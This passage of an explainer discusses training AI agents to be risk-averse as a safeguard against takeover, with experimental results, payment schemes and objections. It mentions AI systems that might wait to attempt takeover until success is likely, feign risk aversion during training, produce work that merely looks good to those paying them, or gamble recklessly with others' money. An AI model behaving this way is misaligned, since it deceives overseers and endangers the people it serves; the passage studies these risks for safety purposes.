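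Caution about money carried over to computing time but hardly at all to other quantities. The same model's rate of CARA choices rose from 23% to 81% for GPU hours and from 21% to 26% for a user's money, but stayed at 15% for lives saved. The benchmark counts low rates for users' money as poor generalization, but they may be the intended result, because the constitution limits the model's caution to its own resources.

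The training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The share of these answers rose from 33% to between 68% and 78% on Qwen3.8-27B, and from 7% to between 12% and 52% on Gemma-4-31B. Part of the increase may come from the training method, because the mineral-museum character also raised the share on Qwen3.8-27B, to 53%. If the impatience is real, deferred payments could be less effective because the agent would give them little weight. The training barely changed general knowledge scores.

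Other methods can also change models' attitudes to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted models to several utility functions, including CARA, and found that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers generally worked better than imitating correct answers. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity instead, and the change carried over to tasks quite unlike the original choices.

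### The scale of stakes

CARA has a scale of 1/β, which is $100 when β = 0.01. An agent with this utility function is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are far below $100 and extremely cautious when they are far above it. It values a coin flip for $1 at 49.9 cents, but it values coin flips for $10,000 and for a billion dollars at $69 each. Tests with prizes of a few dollars therefore can't show whether a model has learned CARA.

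Developers can offer an agent real payments only at low stakes, but its most dangerous choices would involve enormous stakes. Zhang and colleagues trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. One small model, Qwen3-8B, initially chose the safe option in about 2% of the largest gambles. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, but the model still took the risky option nearly a third of the time. The questions were also hypothetical, so they cannot show what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

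Losses produce the opposite problem. An agent with β = 0.01 would pay $540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and about $8,600 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000. It would avoid tail risk so strongly that it would be useless for managing money if it treated the fund's losses as its own. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found a milder form of this trade-off in 50 language models. Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, which can discourage worthwhile risks.

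### Caution about the wrong quantity

Thornley and MacAskill avoid this drawback by making the agent cautious only about its own resources and then paying it to take suitable risks on its principal's behalf. But an agent that is cautious about its own pay can still take reckless risks with other people's money.

Suppose an AI trader with β = 0.01 earns $500 for the safe strategy in the earlier bank example. The gamble pays it $1,000 unless the disaster occurs, in which case it earns nothing. The trader rejects the gamble when the disaster probability a is 1% but accepts it once a falls below about 0.67%, regardless of how much the bank would lose.

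Risk aversion and clawback work much better together. If the AI trader also forfeits $1,000 of savings in a disaster, it accepts the gamble only when a is below about 1 in 3.3 million. The same clawback would hardly matter to a risk-neutral trader. But the agent's loss would stop at $1,000 while the bank's could be unlimited, so the agent would still accept the gamble if the disaster were rare enough. These calculations assume the agent follows the CARA formula exactly, which none of the trained models did. The sample questions that Dhoot and colleagues published involve losses with probabilities of 14% or more, so they are weak evidence of how the models would treat much rarer disasters.

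### Objections to risk-averse AI

Some critics doubt that risk-averse agents would make the world safer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argued that a failed takeover by a weak AI would be far more convincing evidence of danger than a model accepting a deal in a laboratory, and that a risk-averse AI might wait until it was almost sure to succeed. Thornley replied that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, and that paying misaligned agents to reveal their goals is safer.

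Another objection is that when humans can't easily evaluate the work, as with safety research, an agent working for payment has a reason to produce whatever looks good to the person paying. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. In their example, a five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633. Deferred payment requires an agent that is patient and trusts the promise.

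### Whether trained attitudes last

Under some forms of risk aversion, an agent that would reject a single gamble could decide to accept it after noticing that it will face many similar ones, whose risks partly cancel out. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) avoids this problem because the values of independent gambles add up. If the agent values one gamble at −$5, it values a thousand independent copies at −$5,000, so repetition gives it no reason to accept the gamble.

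Further training could still change the preference. Dhoot and colleagues measured their models during and at the end of character training, but did not go on to train them on other tasks. Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, which could weaken risk aversion if it rewards varied results, as training on the best of several attempts does. Critics on LessWrong also objected that a misaligned model might pretend to be risk-averse during training. Thornley answered that risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn before it becomes capable of such deception, but he is not confident that it would carry over to situations very different from training.

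Thornley and MacAskill propose combining risk-aversion training with ordinary reinforcement learning by paying the agent so that its expected utility rises linearly with its expected reward. A payment of −(1/β) log(1 − s) for a reward s between 0 and 1 would do this. With β = 0.01, the agent would receive $69 for a reward of 0.5 and $230 for a reward of 0.9. The extra payment for a high reward offsets the agent's caution, so an agent that is risk-averse about money would be risk-neutral about reward. If the reward ignored losses beyond some point, the agent would still have an incentive to gamble.
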